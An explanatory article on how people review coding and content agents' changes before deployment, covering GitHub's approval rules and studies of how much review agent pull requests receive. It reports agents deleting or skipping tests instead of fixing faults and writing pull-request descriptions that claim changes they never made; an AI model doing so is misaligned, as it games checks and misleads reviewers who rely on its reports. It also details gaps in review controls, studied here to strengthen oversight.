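# Human review of automated code and web-content changes before deployment

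## How an agent's change reaches a live system

Human review of automated changes means that a person checks what a coding agent or content agent has written before it goes live. A coding agent is an AI system that writes and submits changes to a program's code with little or no step-by-step human direction. A content agent drafts, edits or publishes web pages. Programmers reviewed one another's code long before either kind of agent existed, and the agents' work now goes through much the same channels.

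Review is meant to find defects before users do. It also spreads knowledge, since a colleague who has read a change can later repair it, and it establishes who is responsible for the change if something breaks. When an agent writes the code, the reviewer may be the first person to understand what it does.

Code-hosting services follow similar steps to turn a request into a live change. GitHub, which Microsoft owns, is a convenient example because it publishes its rules in detail and has its own coding agent, Copilot cloud agent.

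### From task to pull request

According to GitHub's *Overview of Copilot cloud agent*, a developer can give the agent a task by assigning it an issue (a written bug report or request), typing a prompt into a chat, or mentioning the agent in a comment. A team can also set up an automation that starts the agent on a schedule or whenever somebody opens an issue. When an opened issue triggers the agent, it may start before anyone on the team has read the request.

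Suppose an online shop asks the agent to make its product pages load faster, and the agent produces code that GitHub uses as an example in a post carried by Releasebot's *GitHub Release Notes* (2026). The code saves a temporary copy of each product's data in a cache, so the next visitor does not have to wait for the database.

According to Microsoft's *Explore Agentic Development*, the agent analyses the task and the structure of the repository (the project's store of files and their history), then edits files and runs builds and tests in its own isolated environment. GitHub lets the agent change only one repository per run, and by default the agent can draw on only that repository for context. It opens exactly one pull request per task, and a session stops after 59 minutes. If the shop's mobile app lives in a second repository and relies on the same product code, the agent has not looked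 at the app unless somebody configured wider access.

The approver can learn a lot about this stage, arguably more than about a human colleague's work. GitHub's *Managing agent sessions* explains that session logs record the agent's reasoning and the tools it used. Each commit, or saved set of edits, links to the log and lists Copilot as author and the person who started the task as co-author. The logs don't cover anything the agent had no access to, such as the shop's live traffic.

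The agent then opens a pull request, a proposed code change submitted for review. In Meta's engineering papers, "diff" means the whole proposal, but elsewhere it means the display of the lines that a change adds and removes. On GitHub, a pull request has separate tabs for the description and discussion, the commits, the results of automated checks, and the changed files. The last tab shows the diff, with added lines in green and removed lines in red, and lists the files alphabetically rather than by importance.

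In GitHub's shop example, the approver sees one changed file, which has two faults. The code sets the lifetime of a cached copy to 60, meant as seconds, but the cache expects milliseconds. When the shop renames a product, the code also updates the database but leaves the old name in the cache. A careful reader could find both faults in the changed file. The reader might also wrongly suspect that a missing product would crash the page. Ruling that out requires checking another file, which the pull request did not change and which already handles missing products.

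That is a small example of a change's reach, meaning everything it can affect, including other code, data, pages and users. Engineers often call this the "blast radius". The shop's change takes up a few lines of one file, but it affects every page that displays a product name. If a reviewer catches only the first fault, the wrong units, the second one gets worse. As the code is written, a stale name lasts for 60 milliseconds, which hardly anyone would notice. Once the units are corrected, customers can see the old name for up to a minute.

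### Automated tests

An automated test is a small program that runs part of the software and compares the result with the expected one. For example, a test that fetches a product, renames it and fetches it again would catch a bug that still returns the old name, but only if someone has written that test.

The agent can run tests in its own environment, but the repository usually has separate tests, which run as "workflows" on GitHub's automation service. *Optionally skip approval for Copilot coding agent Actions workflows* (GitHub, 2026) explains that GitHub treats Copilot like an outside contributor to an open-source project, so workflows do not start until a person presses a button. A workflow may hold passwords, access tokens or permissions that a malicious or careless change could misuse, so someone has to look over the code before the main review, without the test results. This step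 adds delay, and since March 2026 administrators have been able to turn off the approval requirement.

When the tests have run, the approver sees a mark for each check. Under GitHub's *About protected branches*, a required check must end as "successful, skipped, or neutral", so a check can satisfy the requirement without having run. GitHub also warns reviewers of AI-written code to watch for tests that the agent deleted or skipped instead of fixing the underlying fault. A deleted test appears in the diff as red lines in a test file, but an approver who looks only at the marks will miss it. The same guidance advises reviewers to run the tests first and then ask whether the code solves the right problem, and to confirm that any newly added software package exists, because AI tools sometimes invent one.

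### Who may approve

The person who gave the agent the task knows best what the change was supposed to do, but is also the most likely to share any misunderstanding because they wrote the prompt. A colleague sees the change without having been involved in the task. The registered owner of the files knows that part of the program but may know nothing about the request.

GitHub's *Review output from Copilot* says that where a repository requires approvals, the approval of the user who set the agent's task does not count towards the required number for its pull request, and another reviewer must approve it. Microsoft's older *Assigning, tracking, and troubleshooting Copilot coding agent tasks* is stricter, saying that the developer who asked for the pull request "cannot approve it", to ensure an independent review. Without the rule, a developer could have an agent write code and then approve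 it alone, bypassing a control meant to involve two people.

The rule takes effect only where the repository requires approvals. On GitHub, administrators can require them for a "protected branch", typically the main shared version of the code. By default, these restrictions do not apply to administrators. On a small team, the developer who sets the agent's tasks is often also the administrator, so independent review may depend on that person choosing not to bypass it.

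Owners come in through a text file. GitHub's *About code owners* describes how a file named CODEOWNERS pairs parts of the repository with people or teams, the code owners. GitHub automatically requests a review from the owners of any file that a pull request modifies, and administrators can make an owner's approval compulsory. Some of the details matter in practice:

- If a file has several owners, approval from any one of them is enough.
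- The last matching line in the file wins, so a later line can hand a folder to somebody else, or leave it with no owner at all. Anyone with write access can then approve changes there.
- GitHub does not request owners' reviews while a pull request is a draft. Microsoft describes Copilot's pull requests as always being drafts, so an owner may get no request until somebody marks the work as ready.

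Review requests also go only to the owners of the files that a change modifies, but the change may affect other files. In the shop example, the owner of the catalogue code gets a request, while the owner of the unmodified file that displays the products doesn't, even though the change alters what that file will display.

An approval can also go out of date if the agent pushes another commit after the reviewer approves. GitHub has an optional setting that cancels approvals when the diff changes. Another optional setting requires approval of the latest version from someone other than the person who pushed last, so a colleague who repairs the agent's work by hand can't be the only one to approve those repairs.

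Since September 2026, the approver need not be a person. GitHub's separate reviewing tool, Copilot code review, could previously only comment. GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026) announced a public preview of an option that lets the tool's approval count towards the required number. The option is off by default, administrators can restrict it to certain file paths, and a new commit cancels the approval. When it is on, a change can be accepted into a repository that requires one approval without a second person having read it. A few days earlier, GitHub (2026) had extended the tool to pull requests written by bots, including its own cloud agent. An administrator who enables both features would do well to test whether the tool's approval counts on the agent's pull requests.

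A pull request can alter the instructions for its own automated review, because GitHub has the reviewing tool read them from repository files on the branch that contains the proposed change. GitHub does this so that developers can try out new instructions before merging them. It reads the CODEOWNERS file, however, from the branch that will receive the change, so a pull request cannot change which human owners are asked to review it.

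### Merge, deployment and revert

Merging a change means accepting it into the shared code; Meta's engineers say "land" instead. A person can merge a change, or GitHub can do it automatically once the change meets every requirement. At this point, the approver no longer sees other people's work. Two changes can each pass their tests and still break the program together if one renames something that the other uses. A merge queue reduces that risk by testing each pull request against the latest shared code plus the pull requests ahead of it, though it catches only the problems that the tests can detect.

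Deployment puts the merged code into the live system. Some teams deploy after every merge and others combine a day's or a week's changes into one release, so the approver of a single pull request may not know which other changes will be released with it. GitHub can block a merge until the change has deployed successfully to a staging environment, a private copy of the system. Even so, the approver has usually decided before the code runs with real customers and data, and with the settings that exist only on the live machines. Many teams therefore release a change to a small share of users first, which is called a canary release.

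If the change turns out badly, the usual remedy is a revert, a later change that undoes it. On GitHub, this is another pull request. GitHub's *Reverting a pull request* notes that if the revert runs into conflicts, someone may have to undo individual commits by hand. Where the branch requires reviews, the revert needs approval too, even when the fix is urgent. A revert restores only the code, so if the shop has already emailed order confirmations with the wrong product name, customers will still have those emails.

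### The path of a web page

Most web pages instead reach the public through a content management system, which is software that stores a site's text and images and lets people edit and publish them without changing the underlying program. Suppose the same shop asks a content agent to shorten its returns page, and the new version gives customers 14 days to send goods back rather than 30.

The agent saves a draft, which the public cannot see, and an editor opens a preview that shows the page roughly as a visitor would see it. Unlike a programmer's view of a change, the preview shows the whole page in its finished layout but does not mark what has changed, and a fluent paragraph with "14 days" in it looks as sound as one with "30 days". Many systems can also compare two versions line by line, which shows the altered number if the editor opens the comparison. The editor cannot tell from either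 view which figure is right, and needs the shop's actual policy or somebody who knows it.

Permission to publish generally depends on a person's role. Some accounts can only write drafts, and others can publish them. This separates the writer from the approver only if the agent has its own account. If the agent works through an editor's account, the page history lists the editor as the author, and the same account can publish the change without a second person reviewing it.

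Some sites keep their pages in a code repository, so a content change goes through a pull request, just as a code change does. GitHub gives the example of a repository that names one code owner for a website's branch and a team for the main code. The editor gets a diff and a formal approval rule, but can't see the finished page during review unless the team also builds a preview.

On publication, the system replaces the old page with the new one. Visitors' browsers and content delivery networks (servers that hold copies close to readers so that pages load quickly) may keep copies of the new page for a while. Search engines store the text, and partner sites or news feeds that syndicate the shop's content republish it under their own addresses. The editor does not see any of these copies when approving the draft.

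Copies of a page make a mistake harder to undo. If a shop publishes an error on its returns page, it can quickly restore the earlier version and clear the caches it controls. It then has to ask its partners to correct their copies and wait for search engines to revisit the page, and it can't correct screenshots that customers have taken.

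## How much human reading agent-written code gets

A project can set GitHub to block a change until someone approves it, but no setting can make the approver read it. An approval without comments looks the same in the records whether the approver read the code carefully for an hour or only glanced at the title. Researchers who study review on a large scale therefore measure things that tend to accompany reading, such as comments, approvals and the time before a merge.

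### One company's drive to double its output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) uses a mid-sized software company's records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set engineers a target of using AI to double the number of pull requests merged per person within twelve months. The company did not cap the use of AI tools and had many new repositories, so it is an unusually favourable case for AI coding.

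Developers started using the tools in different months. He and colleagues compared each developer's monthly output before and after they started, and used developers whose AI use had not changed in the same months to subtract effects common to everyone, such as holidays or the target itself. This comparison is fairly good evidence that AI use raised output. The company-wide review figures are weaker evidence of AI's effect because the study has no second company for comparison. They describe how review changed while AI use grew, and other changes at the company could have contributed.

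Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. The total number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold, while the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5-fold, so there were about twice as many pull requests per reviewer. The median length of a change also rose, from 35 lines to 61. By the end of the period, the company attributed about 90% of pull requests to AI, using its own label, which covers both agents working alone and developers who directed an AI tool closely.

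| Share of pull requests with | At the start | At the end |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A review that includes a human-written comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| Only silent approval from people | about 50% | about 50% |
| An automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

He and colleagues call a review "substantive" if it includes a human-written comment, which is a low bar. They also report that silent approvals doubled for the median reviewer, who wrote comments in about three reviews a month throughout the period but gave roughly twice as many silent approvals by the end. Silent approvals stayed at about 50% of all pull requests in the table because total volume grew as well.

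For every 100 pull requests at the start, people commented on about 39 and left 11 without any human review. By the end, there were 310 pull requests for every original 100, and people commented on about 65 and left about 99 without human review. These estimates are rough, and the percentages and the volume figure may not start from quite the same month. The company's engineers probably commented on more changes than before, but the number that no person reviewed rose about ninefold.

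Reviewers don't seem to have checked code less carefully because it came from AI. He and colleagues compared pull requests by the same author in the same month, adjusting for size, and found that those with an AI label were just as likely to get a human review as the others. The AI-labeled pull requests drew about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer to go from the first human review to merge or closure, but went through the same number of revision rounds. He and colleagues interpret this as more engagement from reviewers rather than more rework by authors.

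That is plausible, but the 20% is elapsed time, which includes nights, meetings and waiting in a queue. The queue did get slower. Among pull requests that received a human comment, the slowest tenth took at least 63 hours from first commit to merge before the surge, at least 114 hours at the peak and about 73 hours in 2026. The figure for all pull requests recovered sooner because a growing share received no human comment. Late in the period, the company also began letting some changes through with AI review and automatic approval.

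### Revert rates

The share of pull requests that were reverts declined slightly across the company, and individual developers' shares did not rise after they started using AI. If thinner review had let through a lot of plainly broken code, reverts should have jumped. He and colleagues treat the result only as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, which is right because the measure misses several kinds of problems.

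The revert rate counts pull requests that undo something, without linking them to the changes they undo, so it can't be used to compare how often read and unread changes needed undoing. The total number of pull requests also tripled, so a flat rate means more reverts. If 2 pull requests in 100 were reverts before, about 6 in 310 would be afterwards, and customers are affected by the number of failures rather than by failures per pull request.

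A revert also requires somebody to notice a fault and decide that undoing the change is the best remedy. Teams often write a fix instead. He and colleagues found no disproportionate rise in fixes after AI-labelled changes, but they could not match fixes to particular files. A security hole that nobody has exploited yet causes no revert, nor does working code that no one on the team understands. Changes merged in the spring of 2026 had little time to cause problems before the records ended. The flat revert rate is therefore reassuring about faults that surface quickly, but it is very little evidence about other faults.

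### Agent pull requests in open source

Studies of public projects cover more projects in less detail. Much of this research uses AIDev, a dataset of more than 932,000 GitHub pull requests that Hao Li, Haoxiang Zhang and Ahmed Hassan released in 2025. Many studies use the 33,596 pull requests from projects with at least 100 stars (GitHub's bookmarks, a rough sign of popularity). Five coding agents wrote these: OpenAI's Codex, GitHub's Copilot, Devin, Cursor and Claude Code. Codex wrote 21,799 of them.

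*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) found no recorded review on 61.4% of the agents' pull requests it examined. Of those with a review, 58.8% had comments only from AI agents, 10.1% only from people and 31.1% from both. In total, 84% of the pull requests had either no recorded review or review by agents alone.

To see whether people treat agents differently, Duma and colleagues then compared 9,616 agent pull requests with 5,574 human ones from the same repositories. The agents' changes lacked a recorded review slightly less often than the human ones, at 28.9% against 34.5%. People took part in almost equal shares of both, 30.1% for agents and 30.8% for humans, but they were less often the only reviewers of agent changes. Of the reviewed changes, 8.1% of the agents' had a human-only review, against 25.2% of the humans'.

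The share of agent pull requests with no recorded review drops from 61.4% to 28.9% entirely because of the choice of repositories. The repositories excluded from the smaller set account for about 24,000 agent pull requests, and roughly 74% of those had no recorded review. Many may come from projects where one developer works largely alone and rarely reviews anything formally. The 61.4% figure is therefore a poor guide to how a team that routinely reviews code handles an agent's work.

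Human comments on agent changes also served different purposes from those on human changes. Duma and colleagues sorted the comments with text rules and found that 25.9% of human comments on agent changes were instructions to an agent, such as telling it to fix a failing check, compared with 1.6% on human changes. Someone giving such an instruction may have read the code closely or may have seen only that a test failed. Even Duma and colleagues' "human review" category includes remarks like "lgtm" ("looks good to me") and "thanks", because they could not reliably separate these from real criticism. The 30% is therefore probably too high as an estimate of how often a person left a considered judgement.

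### Reviews that leave no record

The 61.4% figure also has a weakness that can bias it in the opposite direction. Duma and colleagues classed every pull request without comments as not reviewed, including any that had received a silent approval, because they couldn't reliably tell the cases apart from their data. They warn that a maintainer may inspect a change without leaving a trace.

At the start of the company study, 11% of pull requests had no human review and about 50% had only a silent approval. The rule that no comment means no review would have counted about 61% as unreviewed, although somebody had approved most of those. The match with the open-source figure is a coincidence, but it shows that the rule can make a team that approves most of its pull requests appear to leave most of them unreviewed.

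Reading can also happen before GitHub's record begins. The developer who gave the agent its task may have followed the work in the session log, or read the result on their own machine, and then merged the pull request without comment. On a project with a single maintainer, there's often nobody else to write to. GitHub's records can't show whether a maintainer who merged without comment read every line or none.

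### What reviewers and agents say to each other

When people do leave comments, the conversations give some idea of what they were paying attention to. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026) covers 278,790 review conversations from 300 open-source projects, dating from 2022 to November 2025. Each conversation is attached to a particular block of changed lines. Only 6,519 of the conversations, or 2.3%, began with a person commenting on an agent's code.

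Conversations in which people reviewed agent-written code ran 11.8% longer than those in which they reviewed human-written code. Conversations about human-written code averaged 1.76 comments, so the difference is about one extra comment in every five conversations. Some of the extra discussion had little to do with the code. In one sixteen-turn exchange, a reviewer asked an agent to move part of a change into a separate pull request. The agent said it would, then said it couldn't create one.

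When people reviewed human code, a related code change followed 47.6% of the time without further exchange between a person and an agent, against 17.5% for agent code. Two-thirds of the conversations about agent code were still going at that point because the agent had replied, so the lower figure doesn't mean that agents ignore most feedback. Of the third that ended there, about half led to a change, much like the conversations about human code. Changes became less common in later rounds, so long exchanges with an agent look like a poor use of a reviewer's time.

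Reviewers also asked agents fewer questions. Requests for explanation, such as why the author removed something, made up 31% of people's opening comments on human code and 17% on agent code. On agent code, reviewers more often proposed an edit without asking a question or stating a criticism. A reviewer who doesn't expect a useful answer has good reason not to ask, but asking why is one way a team learns that a change rests on a wrong assumption.

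Zhong and colleagues identified agents by their account names, so their "human" code includes any code that developers produced with AI and submitted from their own accounts. They also selected projects in which AI reviewers had handled at least 100 pull requests, so the results come from teams already used to such tools. The true difference between human and AI code may be larger or smaller than the one they measured.

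### Merge rates

Ehsani, Al Mujahid and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?*, found that projects merged 71.5% of the 33,596 agent pull requests in AIDev's subset of popular projects. Alam, Mondal and Roy (2026), in *Why Are AI Agent-Involved Pull Requests (Fix-Related) Remain Unmerged?*, looked only at the 8,106 intended as fixes. Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh (2026), in *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?*, took the Python projects from AIDev, collected their pull requests again up to November 2025 and excluded any still open. The last column below is calculated from their counts.

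| Agent | Ehsani and colleagues: all tasks | Alam and colleagues: fixes | Mazloomzadeh and colleagues: Python, closed only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | 82.6% | 81.6% | 90.0% |
| Cursor | 65.2% | 68.4% | 53.8% |
| Claude Code | 59.0% | 57.4% | 75.8% |
| Devin | 53.8% | 42.9% | 37.8% |
| Copilot | 43.0% | 42.4% | 69.4% |
| All five | 71.5% | 65.0% | 77.4% |

Copilot comes last in two columns and third in the other, partly because 21.8% of its fixes were still open when Alam and colleagues counted. Excluding those would raise its rate from 42% to 54%. Differences in projects and dates presumably explain the rest of the gap. The figures also predate the agents on sale in autumn 2026, so they are a poor basis for choosing between products.

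Merge rates varied by type of task. According to Ehsani and colleagues, projects merged 84% of documentation changes, 79% of changes to automated checks and 74% of changes to build settings, but 64% of fixes and 55% of attempts to improve performance. A reviewer can judge a corrected sentence in a manual by reading it, but usually has to run the program to judge a performance improvement.

A high merge rate doesn't mean that people examined the code and liked it. In the AIDev data, projects merged 24,014 of the agents' pull requests, but Duma and colleagues found evidence of human participation in the reviews of only 5,350. Even if projects merged all 5,350, the other 18,664 merges, or 78% of the total, had no recorded human review. Some maintainers surely read the code without leaving a record. Developers can also discard an agent's bad attempts before opening a pull request, which raises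 the merge rate and leaves no record that they read the code.

Rejection doesn't show that a person reviewed the change, either. Ehsani and colleagues sampled 600 unsuccessful pull requests and found that 228 (38%) had closed without meaningful human interaction. Another 142 duplicated existing work. Alam and colleagues examined 326 fixes that projects had closed without merging and attributed only 4.6% to a complete lack of review and 5.5% to a review that was started but never finished. The two studies are hard to compare directly because Alam and colleagues had separate categories for closure through inactivity (9.2%) and closure without explanation (4.0%), which Ehsani and colleagues could count as abandoned. Ehsani and colleagues also balanced their sample across the five agents, which gives the less common ones more weight.

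### How reviewers decide what to read

Reviewers sometimes choose not to respond to a pull request. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 239 software practitioners in 31 countries, 78% of whom had reviewed at least ten pull requests they believed were largely AI-written. About the same proportion said they had more pull requests to review since such work became common in their projects. Many respondents said they decide whether a change deserves their attention before reading it in detail.

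Two-thirds wanted the automated tests to pass before they started, 57% wanted a clear description of the change's purpose, and 42% required evidence that a known person would maintain the code afterwards. Only 19% said they applied the same criteria whoever the author was, and 13% said they now left AI-written pull requests until last.

The most common reason for putting off or skipping a review was a vague, generic description, which 65% of respondents chose. About half named very large changes that the author had not split up, and the same proportion named changes in behaviour that came without tests. As one respondent put it, "I no longer review broad generated refactors in one pass." (A refactor reorganises code without meaning to alter what it does.)

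Rahman and colleagues also asked which changes people would accept without further explanation once the tests had passed. Refactors again produced the widest gap, with 52% saying they would probably accept one from a human author but only 20% saying so for AI. The figures were 85% and 67% for documentation, and 8% and 5% for security-sensitive code. Because the question about AI always came second and asked specifically about additional *human* explanation, Rahman and colleagues treat these gaps as upper limits on the effect of authorship.

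Survey respondents reported more careful review than the company's records suggest. Of the 200 who described a real change in their habits, 62.5% said they now checked more actively, for example by running the code themselves or reading the tests closely. The survey recruited partly from people who had left at least one review comment on projects in AIDev, a group that excludes anyone who always approves without comment. People also tend to describe their habits at their best. Still, both the survey and the records could be accurate, since a reviewer can examine a few changes more closely than before while approving the rest without comment.

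In this triage, respondents most often ask at the outset for a tidy description and passing tests, both of which coding agents can produce with almost no effort. Fewer reviewers insist on evidence that a named person understands the change and will maintain it, although that evidence is harder to generate.

### Why the same data give opposite answers

In Duma and colleagues' comparison within the same repositories, agents' changes get more review than human ones if one counts any recorded review, the same amount if one counts any human participation, and much less if one counts only reviews by people alone. Each comparison is correct, but a study that reported only one would give readers a very different impression from a study that reported another.

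A similar problem arises in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026), which uses a separate collection of GitHub data called "Agents in the Wild". Whether agent code gets independent review more or less often than human code depends on how researchers classify a developer who asks an agent for a change, reads the result and approves it. The developer didn't write the code, so this could reasonably count as independent review. It could also count as an author approving their own work, which is close to how GitHub treats it when it refuses to count that person's approval. The developer who had called on the agent was the only person to examine 40.1% of agent pull requests, while the comparable figure for human pull requests was 21.5%.

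Studies also differ in how they recognise an agent. Mazloomzadeh and colleagues identified Codex's changes by branch name, whereas Zhong and colleagues used the account that submitted them. If a developer submits a Codex change through a personal account, it counts as agent code in the first study and as human code in the second.

Agarwal and colleagues found that the share of merged agent pull requests with no human review fell from more than half in mid-2025 to around 14% by early 2026, about the same as for human pull requests. AIDev's agent data come from 2025, when merging without review was most common, so the 61.4% probably overstates how often projects skip review today. But over much the same period, the share of pull requests lacking human review rose from 11% to 32% at the company that He and colleagues studied, where reviewers had three times the volume to deal with and a target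 that rewarded merging.

Agarwal and colleagues also point to a conflict with work by Yu and colleagues, who followed individual reviewers and found that they approved more and commented less over time. Both this and the improvement across projects could be true if teams with strict review rules started using agents later than the enthusiasts did. The average could then rise even while each reviewer became less careful.

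## How a reviewer reads a change and where attention fails

A reviewer usually reads a pull request's description first, then the changed files in the order the tool lists them. While reading, they form an idea of what the code is supposed to do, and then they decide whether to approve it, though in practice these steps overlap. Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026), in *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, tracked the eye movements of 32 practitioners. Most said they read from top to bottom but followed function calls when they came to them.

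Developers commonly say they review code mainly to find defects, but only a small share of their review comments are about defects. In *Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges of Modern Code Review*, Alberto Bacchelli and Christian Bird (2013) sorted 570 review comments from Microsoft teams. They found that 29% suggested improvements to the code, such as a clearer name, and 14% concerned defects. In *Code Reviews Do Not Find Bugs*, Jacek Czerwonka, Michaela Greiler and Jack Tilford (2015), also at Microsoft, found that about 15% of comments pointed to a possible defect and at least half concerned maintainability, meaning how easily people can change the code later.

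These are shares of comments, so they don't measure what share of the defects reviewers caught. A reviewer who points out one serious defect and six poor variable names has done a good review, even though only one comment in seven concerns a defect. To measure what reviewers miss, researchers need code whose defects they already know, so they usually plant the defects themselves.

### Descriptions that do not match the code

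Reviewers form expectations from the description of a change. Suppose the agent in the shop example had written that its change "caches product data and refreshes it when a product is renamed". A reviewer who had read that might see the line that updates the database, assume the refresh is nearby, and move on.

In *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, Gong, Pinna and colleagues (2026) checked how often agents' descriptions disagree with their code. They scored 23,247 closed pull requests from the AIDev dataset on whether the description's length suited the amount of code, whether the agent had changed the kinds of files it mentioned, and whether the wording fitted the type of task. By this score, 406 of them (1.7%) were clear mismatches.

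The true figure is probably higher. Gong and colleagues labelled 600 pull requests by hand and found that the score had a precision of 74% (the share of its flags that were right) and a recall of 55% (the share of real mismatches it caught). If those rates held for the whole set, about 2.4% of the descriptions would be clear mismatches, and partial mismatches would add to that figure.

In 45% of the 432 full or partial mismatches classified by hand, the description included changes that the agent had not made. In 22% it left out significant changes, and in 19% it was boilerplate or unfinished text. The omissions are arguably the worst for a reviewer, because a false claim at least gives the reviewer something to look for.

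A mismatched description often didn't stop a merge, although some of the flags were false alarms. For the four agents other than Copilot, projects merged 62% of flagged pull requests and about 82% of the rest. The gap is wider with Copilot included, at 28% against 80%, because Copilot wrote 234 of the 406 flagged pull requests and projects merged only 8 of those. The wider gap is therefore weak evidence that reviewers usually notice a mismatch.

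Ogenrwot and Businge report a more favourable result in *How AI Coding Agents Modify Code* (2026). They used language models to score how similar descriptions were to the code changes, and agents' descriptions scored slightly higher than people's, at 0.94 against 0.93 on one measure. A high score shows that the description and the code are about the same thing. A description with a false claim that the code refreshes the shop's cache would probably still score well.

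Gong and colleagues suggest three checks for reviewers: that the diff isn't empty, that the description isn't too short for the amount of code, and that the description contains no template phrases such as "I'm starting to work on it". These checks take seconds, but they won't catch a fluent description of something the agent didn't do. To catch that, the reviewer has to find the lines that support each claim, and then look for changed lines that the description doesn't explain.

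### Files in the order shown

GitHub lists changed files alphabetically, so a file's name affects when a reviewer reaches it. In *First Come First Served* (2022), Fregnan, Braz and colleagues tested whether this order matters by asking 106 people, most of them software developers, to review a Java change of five short files. They planted one defect in the first file and an unrelated one in the last, and swapped the two files for about half the participants.

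One defect was in a discount rule. Customers at membership levels 2 to 4 should have received 10% off, but the code left out level 2. The other was a missing `break` statement, which made the program apply the British shipping rule to British orders and then the default rule as well, doubling the charge.

| Defect | Found when its file came first | Found when its file came last |
|---|---|---|
| Discount rule | 34 of 56 (61%) | 18 of 50 (36%) |
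| Missing `break` | 26 of 50 (52%) | 24 of 56 (43%) |

The difference for the discount rule is unlikely to be due to chance, but the smaller difference for the missing `break` could be. Fregnan and colleagues report the discount result as 64% lower odds of finding the defect, which is not the same as a 64% lower chance. On average, participants had the first file on screen for 8.6 minutes and the last for 6.1. Afterwards, about three-quarters said they thought the position of the defects had made no difference to them.

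Rahman, Codabux and Roy (2026), in *Does Order Matter?*, looked for a similar effect in 330,343 real pull requests that changed more than one file. Of the files listed first, 56.7% were later involved in a bug fix, compared with 61.5% of those listed thirtieth. The difference is small and hard to interpret. A file can be thirtieth only in a large pull request, so a file's position partly reflects the size of the pull request. And if more than half of all files count as having had a bug, the measure is a rough guide to what reviewers missed.

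Putting the riskiest file first takes little effort, and the experiment gives some reason to try it. However, moving one file up pushes another down, so the new order helps only if somebody has correctly judged which file is riskiest. The person who gave the agent its task can say in the description where to start, or reviewers can choose for themselves. In earlier research that Rahman, Codabux and Roy summarise, 44.6% of reviewers departed from alphabetical order, often to begin with the largest changes or with files tied to the description.

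### Change size and the 400-line limit

Guides to code review often advise against reviewing more than 400 lines at a time. The number comes from a study at Cisco by SmartBear, a company that sells code-review software. Jason Cohen's *Best Kept Secrets of Peer Code Review* (2006) describes the study, which covered about 2,500 reviews by around 50 developers. Reviewers logged fewer defects per thousand lines as the changes got longer, and SmartBear recommended a maximum of 200 to 400 lines per review.

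SmartBear's study is weak evidence for a particular size limit because nobody knew how many defects the code contained. Suppose reviewers log 3 defects in a 100-line change and 6 in a 600-line change, so the rate falls from 30 defects per thousand lines to 10. They may have read the longer change less carefully, or it may have had fewer defects per line. The data also come from a single company twenty years ago, and SmartBear had a product to sell. So the study is a reason to prefer smaller changes, but not to treat 400 lines as a threshold.

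Reviewers can miss defects even in changes under the limit. The change in Fregnan and colleagues' experiment had five files of at most 63 lines each, or at most 315 lines in total, and 30 of the 106 participants found neither of the two defects.

Rahman, Codabux and Roy found that each additional file in a pull request lowered the odds of any one file receiving a comment by about 8.7%, which is consistent with reviewers dividing their attention among more files. But very small changes may have problems too. Files in pull requests of around ten files were the least likely to need a later bug fix, while files in very small and very large ones were more likely to need one. The researchers suggest that a tiny change may not give reviewers enough context. Developers may also make many tiny changes to files that already have problems.

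Both the length and the complexity of a change affect how well people review it. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) summarises an experiment in which Singh and colleagues (2026) asked 385 developers whether to accept individual code revisions. The developers accepted more of the incorrect revisions when the code was more complex, a difference that a line count would not show.

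*Code Change Characteristics and Description Alignment* (2026) recommends giving agents narrow tasks because projects merge fewer of the agents' larger changes. That seems sensible, though a merge rate doesn't show whether reviewers found the faults. Where a team splits the work also matters. If one pull request adds a shop's product cache and another changes how the shop renames products, neither diff shows that the old name stays in the cache, so each reviewer could read every line and still miss the fault.

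### Working out what the code should do

A reviewer can't judge whether code is right without knowing what it is for. Programmers who write a change by hand have to understand the existing code well enough to make their change work. In *Why reviewing AI-generated code is devilishly hard* (2026), Diomidis Spinellis points out that reviewing an agent's change doesn't test understanding in this way, so people can approve code they only think they understand. He draws on psychological research in which people overestimated how well they could explain devices such as sewing machines and can openers. His argument is plausible, but he has not tested it on code reviewers.

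Khojah and colleagues' experiment shows a related gap between what reviewers say and what they do. Participants from 20 organisations reviewed four Python files. The code came from open-source projects and predated ChatGPT, but the researchers labelled some passages as AI-generated and added an invented prompt to each. They rotated the labels so that some participants saw a passage labelled and others saw it unlabelled.

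People spent longer looking at labelled code. The label added about 5 seconds to a passage that normally took 15, and 15 seconds, or 60%, to a more complex one. Many participants said they read the labelled code more thoroughly, but their eyes moved across it in jumps of the same length as on unlabelled code, and closer reading usually produces shorter jumps. Jump length is only an indirect measure of care, and Khojah and colleagues did not count how many of the planted faults people found, so we can't tell whether the extra time helped them find more faults.

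Fourteen of the 32 participants used the prompt in their review. Five treated it as a requirement and checked the code against it, seven used it as an explanation of what the code did, and two did both. Checking code against the prompt is a good way to catch an agent that misunderstood its task, but it doesn't help if the prompt was incomplete. The shop asked for faster product pages and didn't mention renaming products, so code that shows customers an old name can fully satisfy the prompt.

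### Automation bias and the decision to approve

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output with less checking than it needs. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) reviews the research and describes two kinds of error that result from this bias. A person makes an error of commission by following wrong advice, and an error of omission by missing a problem that the machine did not flag.

A reviewer of the shop's code could make an error of commission by accepting the wrong lifetime for the cached copy, or an error of omission by failing to notice that nothing clears the old product name. A diff helps more with the first error because it highlights the line containing the wrong number, while a missing step has no line to highlight.

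Automated review can add to the second problem. One respondent quoted in *Automated Code Review In Practice* (2024) worried that reviewers would assume that "if any other issue exists, the bot would have written it."

Few experiments have measured how well people find faults in an agent's work. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct recent one. Thirty-six people who knew at least basic Python used a coding agent on six short programming tasks. The agent's code was correct in two tasks and failed the supplied checks in another two. In the remaining two, it passed the checks but broke one of the requirements. The instructions warned participants that the checks covered only basic functionality.

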